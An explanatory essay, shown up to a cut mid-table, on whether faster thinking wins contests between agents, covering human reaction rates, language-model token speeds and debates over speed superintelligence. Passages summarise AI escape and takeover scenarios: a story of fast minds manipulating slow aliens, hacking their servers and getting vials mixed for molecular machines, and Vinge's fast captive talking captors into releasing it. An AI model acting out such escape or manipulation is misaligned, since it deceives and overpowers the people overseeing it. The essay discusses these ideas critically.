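# Does thinking faster win? Speed of thought and real-time response in contests between intelligent agents

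## What it means to think faster, and how speed enters a contest

If one agent thinks faster than its rivals, but no better, does it beat them? The question comes up in economic research on financial markets, in psychological work on reaction time, and in writing on artificial intelligence about what a mind running many times faster than a human one could do. The answer depends a lot on whether the agents must respond in real time, with the world changing while they think.

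Readers of a web forum on rationality argued about this in 2010, in the comments under *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, a post about a novel by the Australian science-fiction writer Greg Egan. One of them had quoted a remark from *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), an extract from the philosopher Russell Blackford's interview with Egan for the magazine *Aurealis*. Egan was arguing that humans stand on an equal footing with any other beings that reason abstractly, and he compared two of his computers. Given enough patience and floppy disks, he said, his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, "apart from responding to external events in real time".

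One reader thought the exception mattered more than Egan allowed, because visiting aliens would hardly give humanity a billion years and a giant notebook to catch up before trading with it or invading. Another reader agreed that a faster agent can beat a slower one, but asked what that reveals about the nature of intelligence and wanted a case without a rival. The first reader largely conceded the point about the nature of intelligence but kept the practical one. Even when two minds think at almost the same speed, the quicker one answers first in class, bids first on the contract and finishes its experiment first. The reader's example without a rival was a meteor heading for a planet, where faster-thinking inhabitants would in effect have more time to prepare.

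The meteor is a good example because speed counts in it even without an opponent. The meteor and the contract both set an external deadline. Without one, a slow mind reaches the same conclusions as a fast one, only later, and loses nothing by it. A real-time contest is one in which the world keeps changing while the agents think. A rival adds a deadline that depends on how fast the rival is.

### Several things that go by the name of speed

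Response latency is the time between an event and the agent's action in response. Throughput is the amount of thinking done per second, including work done in parallel. An agent can have high throughput and still respond slowly, so the two shouldn't be confused. An insurer with 20,000 employees does about 160,000 hours of thinking in a working day, or roughly two working lifetimes. Yet if a competitor cuts its prices, the insurer may need three weeks to respond, because the analysts must finish before the committee can meet, and the committee must decide before the lawyers can draft. A lone trader does a tiny fraction of that thinking but responds to a price change within a minute.

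More analysts would not help the insurer much, because its delay comes from serial thinking, meaning steps that must be done one after another.

Quality of thought is how good an agent's conclusions are when time is not limited. According to a commenter under Blackford's post, the chess program Rybka played about 400 rating points better than Chessmaster on the same hardware. On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about 91 percent. Because the hardware was the same, the difference lay in what each program did with its steps. Chess ratings come from timed games, so the comparison is only a rough guide to play without a clock.

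The speed ratio is how many times faster one mind runs than another when the thinking is otherwise the same. From it follows subjective time, how long an interval is for the faster mind:

subjective time = outside time × speed ratio

At a speed ratio of 10, an hour on the wall clock holds ten hours of thought, and the fifth of a second in which a driver notices a brake light holds two seconds. A faster mind also has a shorter response latency, but by less than the ratio suggests, since only part of a response is thinking:

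response latency = sensing + (thinking ÷ speed ratio) + moving

Eyes and arms do not speed up with the mind behind them.

### How fast people are

Simple reaction time, the minimum a person needs to respond to a stimulus, such as by pressing a button when a light comes on, is the simplest human latency to measure. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports that Francis Galton found visual latencies below 190 milliseconds in young subjects in the nineteenth century. Recent large studies report longer times that vary markedly between laboratories, which Woods and colleagues attribute partly to delays in the computers used for timing. *The Victorians were still faster than us* (Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy, 2015) argues that people have slowed down, but it puts Galton's sample at about 208 milliseconds after adjusting for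 his use of the fastest of three trials. On either account, simple reaction time is roughly a fifth of a second.

Choosing takes longer. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick varied the number of options in a forced-choice task and found, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* relates, that reaction time rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of options:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(number of options)

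So each doubling of the options adds the same delay, b. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a rate of about 5 bits per second for experiments of this kind, where a bit is the answer to one yes/no question with even odds. At that rate, each doubling adds about a fifth of a second.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected such rates across many activities and concluded that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, which at 5 characters a word is 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Speech is slightly faster, at 13 bits per second for the recommended narration pace of 160 words a minute. Looking without moving is no faster.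 Tommy Cherry solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds spent inspecting it. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took it in at about 11.8 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second, from Zheng and Meister |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing among options in the laboratory | about 5 |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
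| StarCraft, professional player | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards, record holder | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speech across 17 languages | 39 |

The entries differ by a factor of ten, so "about 10" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The figure also depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not.

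Critics have objected to this choice. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could make the rate much higher (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). He and J. Andrew Pruszynski then published *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* in *Nature Neuroscience* (cited in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*). *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower estimate of 3 to 4 bits per second, but it measured only the capacity to select and prioritise information.

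The two sides are partly measuring different things, and both figures are useful. Ten bits per second is a fair baseline for the deliberate thinking behind a bid or a chess move, but not for a fencer's footwork, which relies mostly on the kind of processing that Sauerbrei says the estimate leaves out.

Zheng and Meister also find that deliberate thinking is serial. A person who faces two tasks at once must finish deciding on one before starting on the other, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would shrink if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each. Such a person would have a throughput of 10,000 bits per second. But each thought would take as long as it does now, so anyone who needed a particular thought finished before a deadline would be no better off.

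Zheng and Meister argue that people can manage at this rate because human ancestors settled in a niche where the world is slow enough for it. Snails do well in an even slower niche, but a snail crossing a highway is too slow to avoid the cars.

### Three ways in which speed helps

Imagine two minds of equal quality, one ten times faster than the other, which meet in three contests.

In the first example, a buyer publishes a specification at noon and promises a contract to whoever first submits a bid that meets it. Working out such a bid takes the slower mind ten hours and the faster mind one, so the faster mind wins the contract at one o'clock. This is acting first, which means taking a prize before a rival does. The size of the lead hardly matters here. With a speed ratio of only 1.1, the faster mind would have submitted its bid about 55 minutes before the slower mind and still won the contract.

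Next they play chess with 90 minutes each on the clock. Moving early earns nothing, but the faster mind has 15 hours of subjective time to its opponent's hour and a half, and it can use them to look deeper into the same positions. This is thinking longer, which means doing more thinking before the same deadline. The size of the ratio matters here, but only as far as the faster mind finds better moves in the extra hours. In a position where both players see the best move within a minute, the extra time doesn't help. If there were no clock, the two minds would play equally well.

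Then they fence. Suppose a thrust lands 300 milliseconds after it starts. The slower fencer needs 80 milliseconds for delays in the eyes and nerves, 120 to decide and 150 to move the blade across. That totals 350, which is too late, so this fencer has to guess where the thrust will go. If thrusts come high or low with equal chance, a guessed parry stops half of them. The faster fencer decides in 12 milliseconds instead of 120, so it can see where the thrust is going, complete the parry at 242 milliseconds and stop every thrust. The faster fencer is answering in time, which means seeing a rival's move and replying before it takes effect.

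The numbers in the fencing case are invented, but two features of it hold more generally. First, thinking ten times faster cut the response latency by less than a third, because the nerves and the arm were no quicker. Second, the gain came all at once, when the latency fell below 300 milliseconds. A speed ratio of 1.8 would have been enough for that, and a ratio of a thousand would stop no more thrusts than a ratio of ten. Crossing that threshold changes the game, because the faster fencer can then choose after seeing what the other has done, instead of both choosing blind.

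The examples from 2010 involve different combinations of these three advantages. Bidding first and answering first in class are cases of acting first. The meteor is a case of thinking longer, so speed helps there even without a rival. The aliens who invade before humanity has caught up would have all three advantages. Many contests mix them, and a small rule change can replace one with another. If the buyer collected bids until Friday and took the best, bidding at one o'clock would give no advantage in itself, and the faster mind would do better to keep thinking until Friday.

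### An edge and a decisive advantage

Speed can help a side without ensuring that it wins. One measure of the advantage is the slower side's chance of winning when it plays as well as the rules allow. Between equals that chance is one half. If speed lowers it to 45 percent, the faster side has an edge. A decisive advantage is an edge so large that the slower side has little or no chance, whatever it does within the rules. The faster mind has a decisive advantage in the race for the contract, since no plan gets a ten-hour job done in under an hour. In the chess game its edge may not be decisive.

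Repetition makes the distinction somewhat less sharp. A side that wins 55 percent of independent points wins a match of 101 points about 84 percent of the time, and a match of 1,001 points more than 99.9 percent of the time. But the slower side in such a match can improve its chances by arranging for fewer points, an option the losing bidder lacks.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar phrase, "decisive strategic advantage", to mean something much larger, a lead in technology and other resources big enough to dominate the world. A trading firm can have a decisive advantage in the race for one order without being close to dominating anything. To argue that speed also leads to the larger kind of advantage, one would need to show how many contests speed decides and whether the gains add up.

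There are four main views on whether faster thinking wins. Some believe that a mind running many times faster than its rivals would beat them at nearly anything that mattered. Others, Egan among them, hold that speed is no part of intelligence, because a slow mind with enough time can understand whatever a fast one does. A third view is that the outside world sets the pace, since even a fast mind has to wait for experiments and construction. The fourth is that the value of speed depends on the rules of the contest, since the same lead of a few seconds can win the whole prize under one rule and nothing under another. Some of these views are compatible. Someone can think that speed is no part of intelligence and that it wins contests anyway, and the reader who first raised the issue of real time in 2010 came close to saying this.

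## The case that a much faster mind would win

In the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term speed superintelligence for a system that can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, also lists collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice.

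Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a human brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. On hardware that runs ten times faster, it would have the same thoughts in a tenth of the time. Nobody has built such an emulation, but the example isolates the effect of speed because the quality of thought stays the same.

People who expect such a mind to win argue roughly as follows. Electronic parts are so much faster than neurons that a mind could physically run many times faster than a human one. Such a mind could do far more thinking between one event and the next, and to it, its rivals would hardly seem to move. People have often won conflicts with much smaller advantages, so an advantage this large ought to be decisive.

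### Faster parts

Even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second, at least ten million times as often. Machines also move information faster. The quickest nerves carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while wires carry them at more than half the speed of light. *Superintelligence 5* puts this advantage at a factor of about two million.

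Computers are far from the physical limit on speed. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg estimates that ordinary matter can make about 10¹⁵ transitions a second before the energy involved starts to break chemical bonds, and that the switches in existing computers are about 100,000 times slower. But clock speeds in ordinary processors have risen only modestly since 2002, when Intel introduced a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

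*How smart could a superintelligence get?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of advanced AI. It concludes from the same comparison that physics allows minds to think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and possibly millions or billions of times faster.

### More thought for every event

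In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are consistent with the speeds, since five hours at the lower speed equal 5.7 years at human speed, and eight hours at the higher speed equal about 913 years.

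The table gives the subjective length of some outside intervals. It takes New York and London to be 5,570 km apart.

| Outside interval | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 10,000 | Ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple human reaction (0.2 s) | 2 seconds | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| One second | 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes | 11.6 days |
| One day | 10 days | 27 years | 2,740 years |
| Light from New York to London (19 ms) | 0.19 seconds | 3.1 minutes | 5.2 hours |
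| Message and reply between them by optical fibre (53 ms) | 0.53 seconds | 8.8 minutes | 15 hours |

Bostrom imagines a friend of the emulation dropping a teacup. If the emulation thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, it sees the cup sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is a bit generous, since a one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter of subjective time. The emulation would still have plenty of time to decide what to do about the cup, but whether it could catch it would depend on how fast its arms could move.

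Yudkowsky took the idea much further in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story in which humans are the fast minds. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit a second, and stop after a month and a half. The pattern turns out to be a picture. By the time the next picture arrives ten years later, physicists have used the first to make good guesses about the laws of the world it shows. People eventually conclude that they live in a simulation and that slow-thinking aliens outside it are sending the pictures.

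The humans study the aliens' psychology, talk them into granting internet access and break into their servers. Then they pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The vials contain the beginnings of molecular machines, which let the humans act in the aliens' world at closer to their own pace. The whole process takes three alien days from the first conversation, or half a billion human years.

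That is a speed ratio of about 60 billion, thousands of times larger than the speed gap between transistors and neurons. The story shows well what thinking longer could mean, because the humans make up for scarce data by thinking at great length about each piece. It is weaker as an argument about speed alone, because the average human in it has an IQ of 140, and Yudkowsky ends by saying that the humans were smarter than the aliens as well as faster. The aliens also never suspect anything, so the story doesn't explore what a slow side could do once it was on its guard. And although the humans need only about 35 alien minutes to learn the aliens' psychology, win their trust and work out their network, the mail and the laboratory work still run at the aliens' pace.

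### Rivals that hardly move

Some people who make this argument show a slow-motion film of commuters waiting on a platform. The camera recorded 1,300 frames a second and the film plays at 50, so the commuters move only 26 times slower than in life, yet the film at first looks like a photograph. The viewer is then asked to imagine a mind that thinks ten million times faster than a person and so does ten million years of thinking in one year. People would seem about as active as plants or rocks to such a mind, and a lot could happen to them before they noticed.

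Much smaller ratios would also make a contest very uneven. At a ratio of 100, the slower side gets less than four days of thinking for every year its rival gets. A company that could open its offices only four days a year would struggle against a competitor that was open all year, however well it kept its plans secret. The faster mind can also prepare everything it says. A two-second pause in a negotiation gives it more than three minutes to consider its answer from several angles and check its facts.

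A fast opponent does not have to be clever to win. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives the example of a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors with a high-speed camera. It watches the human hand as it opens and picks whatever beats it. The game is fair when both players choose without seeing the other's move, but once the robot can react in time, the person may lose every round, and practice won't help.

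### From an advantage to a win

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine might gain a decisive advantage by being far ahead of humans on just one or two dimensions. Groups of people have repeatedly come to dominate other groups through fairly small leads in science, technology and planning, although their brains hardly differed. Yudkowsky and Soares give the Spanish conquistadors as an example and add that small leads can compound very quickly.

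However, the conquistadors did not think faster than the people they conquered. They had steel, horses, ships and many local allies, and they benefited from smallpox. The example supports the claim that a side can win without an overwhelming advantage, but it doesn't show how a lead in thinking time would turn into advantages like ships and steel. The most likely way is through compounding, in which a side that thinks faster improves its tools sooner, then uses the better tools to make the next improvement. The speed of this process depends on how much of the work is thinking.

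*Superintelligence 5* explains why the slower side often can't make up the difference with numbers. Someone who works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one of them would. A fast mind can do a whole group's jobs one after another, but a group can't get through thinking that has to be done in sequence any faster than its members can. Groups do combine different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches one at a time, as long as it could think of them.

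### Distance grows with speed

The last two rows of the table show a drawback of high speed. Signals already travel close to the physical limit, and Sandberg notes that optical fibre carries them at about 70 percent of the speed of light. So as a mind speeds up, signals to and from distant places take longer in subjective time.

To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, light travels only about 300 metres per subjective second, roughly the speed of an airliner. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on a web forum, concludes that such a mind could hold a live conversation only with minds in the same building or on the same local network. Reaching a distant website would take a subjective day or two, so the mind would be better off keeping its own copy of most of the internet. The essay compares these delays with those in the Roman Empire, or in the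 United States before the telegraph. When new ideas arise faster than they can spread, separate groups diverge in language and culture. Very fast minds on different continents might do the same, which would make it harder for them to act as one side in a conflict.

Transmission delay does little to help a human opponent, since the cable delays everyone's messages equally and people are too slow to gain from being close. It could matter a lot between two fast minds. Suppose something happens in London that a person there would need 0.2 seconds of thinking to answer, ignoring the time for sensing and moving. A mind in London with a speed ratio of 10 answers in 20 milliseconds. A mind in New York with a ratio of a million must wait 27 milliseconds for the news and another 27 for its answer to cross the Atlantic, so it comes second however fast it thinks, unless it moves closer.

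Distance also limits the size of a single mind. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a mind whose parts must all exchange signals every nanosecond would have to fit on a desk. Sandberg concludes that fast computation favours small systems that receive strong signals over large systems that deal with weak, uncertain signals.

### Clock speed is not thinking speed

The argument so far assumes the large speed ratios. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the researcher Ege Erdil disputes the usual way of estimating them, testing it against the language models of the time.

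A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce the tokens of a single answer one after another. For each token, the model passes numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers).

Erdil takes the A100, an Nvidia graphics processor, or GPU, widely used for this work. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but the chip does very little in one tick. Fetching data from its nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Such delays, together with the time it takes to start a job, mean that any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, which is more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds. A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with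 at least two multiplications that must follow one another. So:

time per token = 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

output speed = 1 ÷ 0.020 seconds = 50 tokens per second

Each token thus takes about 28 million clock cycles. The chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, so its total throughput is much higher than 50 tokens a second, but no user gets an answer sooner.

Erdil also compares how much arithmetic brains and models do. The brain is commonly estimated to perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 chip, though the brain uses 20 watts and the chip 700. A leading model in early 2024 needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so a brain's worth of computing could have run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concludes that these models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they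 were far better at parallel work.

The calculation is a good reason to stop quoting the factor of ten million, but it does not show that machines must be slow. The figure of 100 microseconds applies when the chip's owner wants to keep it busy. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. To come near that, a large model would have to spread its matrices over many chips, and moving data between them also takes time. But a customer who cared more about speed than cost could get part of the speedup.

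In the comments, several readers defended the comparison between transistors and neurons. One pointed out that no useful thought happens within a single neural spike either, so neurons have overhead too. Another argued that because a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01, there is plenty of room to run the brain's computation faster, if anyone learns how to run it on silicon. That is a sensible argument that there is room for a speedup, but it doesn't establish a particular ratio.

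A third reader, who works on chips for running AI models, proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and the reader estimated that the model would run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil objected that a single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and that light could not cross it quickly enough to sustain the clock speed. The reader then proposed using thousands of small chips with optical links. They did not settle whether that would work, and the reader conceded that the hardware would not be cheap.

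Gwern makes a more practical case, starting from a Cerebras demonstration in which a language model finished a task in 1.5 seconds while writing 1,500 tokens a second. To speed this up, engineers could, for example, design a terser programming language, so that a program took fewer tokens, or train the model to reach its answer with less written reasoning. They could also merge several layers into one wide one, which removes serial steps, and build the finished model directly into the circuits of a chip. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if all this together made the task 150 times faster, bringing it down to 10 milliseconds, about the time a virtual-reality headset takes to draw a new picture. This is an informed guess, and Gwern doubts that anyone would ever need a complicated program that quickly.

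Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection by making a large allowance for overhead. They suppose that the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in series:

speed ratio = 1,000,000,000 operations per second ÷ (1,000 operations per spike × 100 spikes per second) = 10,000

The allowance of a thousand steps counts only steps that must happen one after another. Any number of transistors may work in parallel at each step, so the machine could be enormous and the ratio would still be 10,000. The allowance covers passing on the information in a spike but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though the authors would be surprised if that needed well over a thousand steps in series. They also say they are describing what is physically possible, not predicting what an accurate simulation of a neuron would take.

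The two calculations are closer than they look. Suppose, very roughly, that one multiplication in a language model does the job of one round of spikes in a brain. At a hundred spikes a second, a round takes 10 milliseconds. The machine is then 100 times faster per step if a multiplication takes Erdil's 100 microseconds, and about 2,200 times faster at the 4.5-microsecond minimum. Nobody knows whether the assumption is right. But if it is even roughly right, the chips of 2020 could already carry out sequential steps faster than neurons, and the main uncertainty is how many steps a machine would need for a human-quality thought.

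Erdil accepts that AIs can think faster than people, but objects to the factor of ten million and to measures of speed that ignore quality. One of the critics expects future systems to do the work of a good start-up founder 10 to 100 times faster when they don't have to wait for other people. Erdil would probably agree that some AI system could reach such a speed, but would credit better software or more computing power rather than higher clock speeds. A ratio of 100 is far below the ratios in Bostrom's examples, but the slower side would still get only about four days of thinking for every year the faster side gets.

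### How fast machines were in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, leading models at standard service still wrote at close to the speed Erdil had calculated. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which also has a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times standard speed. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens a second for the largest model of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

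Specialised chips were much faster. Cerebras, a California company, builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, which shortens the distance data must travel. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol would run on them at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. That was 6.7 times faster than the next-fastest cloud service running on GPUs and 23 times faster than the median, as VentureBeat reported in *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026).

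These comparisons come close to isolating speed. Ultrafast is a new way of serving an existing model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* explains, and Cerebras claims in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) that it loses no quality. If so, two copies of Sol, one on each service, could differ only in speed, by a factor of up to 14. A contest between them would directly test whether thinking faster wins.

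Output speed is only part of response latency. Digital Today reports that a request to Kimi K2.6 with 10,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras chips and 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service. Writing 500 tokens at 981 a second takes about half a second, so the other five seconds or so presumably went on reading the request and reasoning about it. The most capable models can be slower still. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in its Max setting, takes 208 seconds to begin its answer, against a median of about 15 seconds for models in its price range. In a live argument, a person could make several points in that time. Astra also needs 19.1 minutes for an average task in the firm's Intelligence Index, against a median of 12.5.

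The speed ratio compares minds whose thinking is otherwise the same, so dividing a model's tokens per second by a person's words per second doesn't measure it. Erdil estimates that 50 tokens a second is about 20 words a second. At that rate, Ultrafast writes up to 300 words a second, 150 times as many as a typist at 120 words a minute. But people do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at a glance, while the reverse is true on other problems.

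A better measure is how long a person and a model each take to do the same task equally well. If a task takes a person eight hours and a model 19.1 minutes, the model is 25 times faster at that task. This ratio exists only for tasks the model can do, and it can vary widely between them. According to Erdil, computers write text about 20 times faster than people but multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster.

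The ratio can also be below one. One of Erdil's critics claimed that computers have been far faster than humans at every task people have got them to do. Erdil replied that people tend not to count a task as done until the computer does it fast. He said that in 1997, chess programs on home computers needed far more time to think than the best human players to match them.

Models have also tended to lose serial speed as they improve. A model with more layers needs more steps in a row for every token. One with larger matrices must fetch more numbers from memory, and if it no longer fits on one chip, the chips must wait for data from each other. GPT-4 took longer per token than the weaker GPT-3.5. Longer written reasoning adds to the delay, because the model must finish it before answering.

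Designers can reduce the trade-off between speed and quality. DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Gwern suggests improving the quality of a small, fast model by running ten copies at once and keeping the best answer, which might match that of a model ten times the size. This works only if the copies make different mistakes and there is a way to identify the best answer.

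The argument for the fast mind assumes that speed can increase while the quality of thought stays the same. Developers usually have to give up some quality to gain speed, or some speed to gain quality. If a company spends its hardware budget on a very fast model, its rival may have spent the same amount on a slower one that thinks better.

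## Whether speed is part of intelligence

A developer can trade speed against quality only if the two are different things. Egan's comparison of his two computers relies on the same distinction, but he draws the much bolder conclusion that humans could eventually understand anything another being understands, however fast that being thinks.

### The notebook argument

Egan begins with a result from computer science. A computer that can perform a small set of basic operations is Turing-complete, which means that with enough memory and time it can run any program that any other computer can run. A faster machine finishes sooner, and a machine with several processors can work on different parts of a program at once, but neither can compute anything a slower machine can't.

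In *Interview with Greg Egan*, Egan then extends the argument from computers to minds by analogy, saying only that he suspects something broadly similar is true of them. If so, anyone who has mastered abstract reasoning would have a complete set of general-purpose tools. Other beings might use those tools faster or know more facts, but they wouldn't have any that humans lack. Humans could make up for the difference in speed with patience and the difference in memory with a very large notebook.

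The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds a more confident version of this view. He regards people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If brains lack something that no machine could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

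In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch adds that people can keep up with any faster thinker by using the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. His doubt matters a lot in a contest, because even if humans could catch up eventually, whoever had the faster hardware first would be ahead in the meantime.

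Deutsch's reply to Rees also moves rather quickly from "this has an explanation" to "a human could grasp the explanation". An explanation might have too many interacting parts for a person to hold in mind. One participant in the forum discussion made this objection, arguing that a limit on memory is in effect a limit on which theories a mind can entertain. Another replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it. They disagreed partly because the first was judging the mind as it is, while the second was judging it together with everything it could build.

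### The ant and the dog

In the 2010 exchange about Egan's remark, a reader suggested that if a person with a notebook counts as a universal computer, then so does an ant with unlimited ground on which to lay scent trails. But it is hard to believe that the ant could learn quantum theory from a human this way, however patient it was.

The ant shows that a very simple system can be Turing-complete. The mathematician John Conway constructed a universal computer inside his Game of Life, a flat grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, and nobody thinks the grid understands anything. So Turing-completeness alone can't make humans the equals of advanced aliens. Egan limits his claim to beings that have mastered abstract reasoning, which excludes the ant. But his conclusion then depends on what abstract reasoning can do, and the theorem about computers doesn't settle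 that.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that simply runs faster. He thought even such a mind could be dangerous. Vinge imagined you locked in your house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Each of their minutes would give you almost two years to think, and he had little doubt that you would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led them to set you free.

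"Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and is close to what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. Vinge imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" That seems very unlikely, because the dog would still be choosing between the same things, only sooner. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

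Deutsch would probably agree about the dog. He told Patel that an ape could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, because the ape mainly lacks the right program. So Vinge and Deutsch both think the program matters more than the speed. They disagree about whether there could be minds as far above humans as humans are above dogs. This is very hard for humans to check, because they can't list the ideas they are unable to have.

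Speed matters more in a contest if the notebook argument is right. If every reasoning mind can reach the same conclusions, one mind can be ahead of another only by thinking faster, remembering more or knowing more to begin with. But if Vinge is right that minds can differ in quality as much as dogs and people do, a slow mind might beat a much faster one because it sees options the fast one would never think of.

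### Who does the understanding

Another common objection to Egan draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. His answers look like those of a native speaker, but Searle says he still doesn't understand Chinese. One critic of Egan argued that a human who spent millions of years working through an alien's thoughts would be in the same position. The human would carry out the steps, but if anything understood the thoughts, it would be the whole system of human, rules and notebook.

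A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gave the example of the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but values that grow extremely fast. With an infinite notebook and endless time, the participant could probably calculate A(5, 5) but would have no sense of what the answer meant. Even A(4, 2), a much smaller case, has 19,729 digits.

Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he was cleverer with his pencil than without it. But Einstein could take the results on the paper back into his head and reason further with them. Someone who copied out an alien's thoughts one symbol at a time might not be able to. A plausible reason, given by a commenter under the *Interview with Greg Egan*, is that understanding complex relationships requires holding many of their parts in mind at once. A notebook stores the parts but doesn't put them all in view together.

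This is a good objection to the claim that a patient human could understand anything. It matters less in a contest. A clerk who carried out a champion's chess program by hand would make the same moves without knowing why they were good, but would lose because each move would take far too long.

### When patience runs out

Just how long would it take? Sejnowski, a neuroscientist whose estimate Dennett (1987) cites in *Fast Thinking*, put the brain's processing rate at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same figure that Erdil uses. Suppose a person with a notebook performs one operation a second:

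time to follow one second of thought = 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 32 million years

An hour of the alien's thinking would take about 114 billion years, roughly eight times the age of the universe. Deutsch's remedy works here, since a fast enough computer could do the same thinking in an hour. But for some problems even an enormous increase in speed is not enough.

Deutsch mentions one of them himself, the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. He concedes to Patel that there are many cases people couldn't solve in the age of the universe. The obvious method is to check every route:

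number of routes = (n − 1)! ÷ 2

Here n is the number of cities, and (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers up to n − 1. Twenty-five cities have about 3.1 × 10²³ routes. A better method starts with short stretches, records the best way through each group of cities, and builds longer routes from those records. It takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, or 21 billion for 25 cities. The table counts checking a whole route as one step, which understates the work of the obvious method, checking every route.

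| Method for 25 cities | One step a second | A million steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Check every route | 9.8 million billion years | 9.8 billion years |
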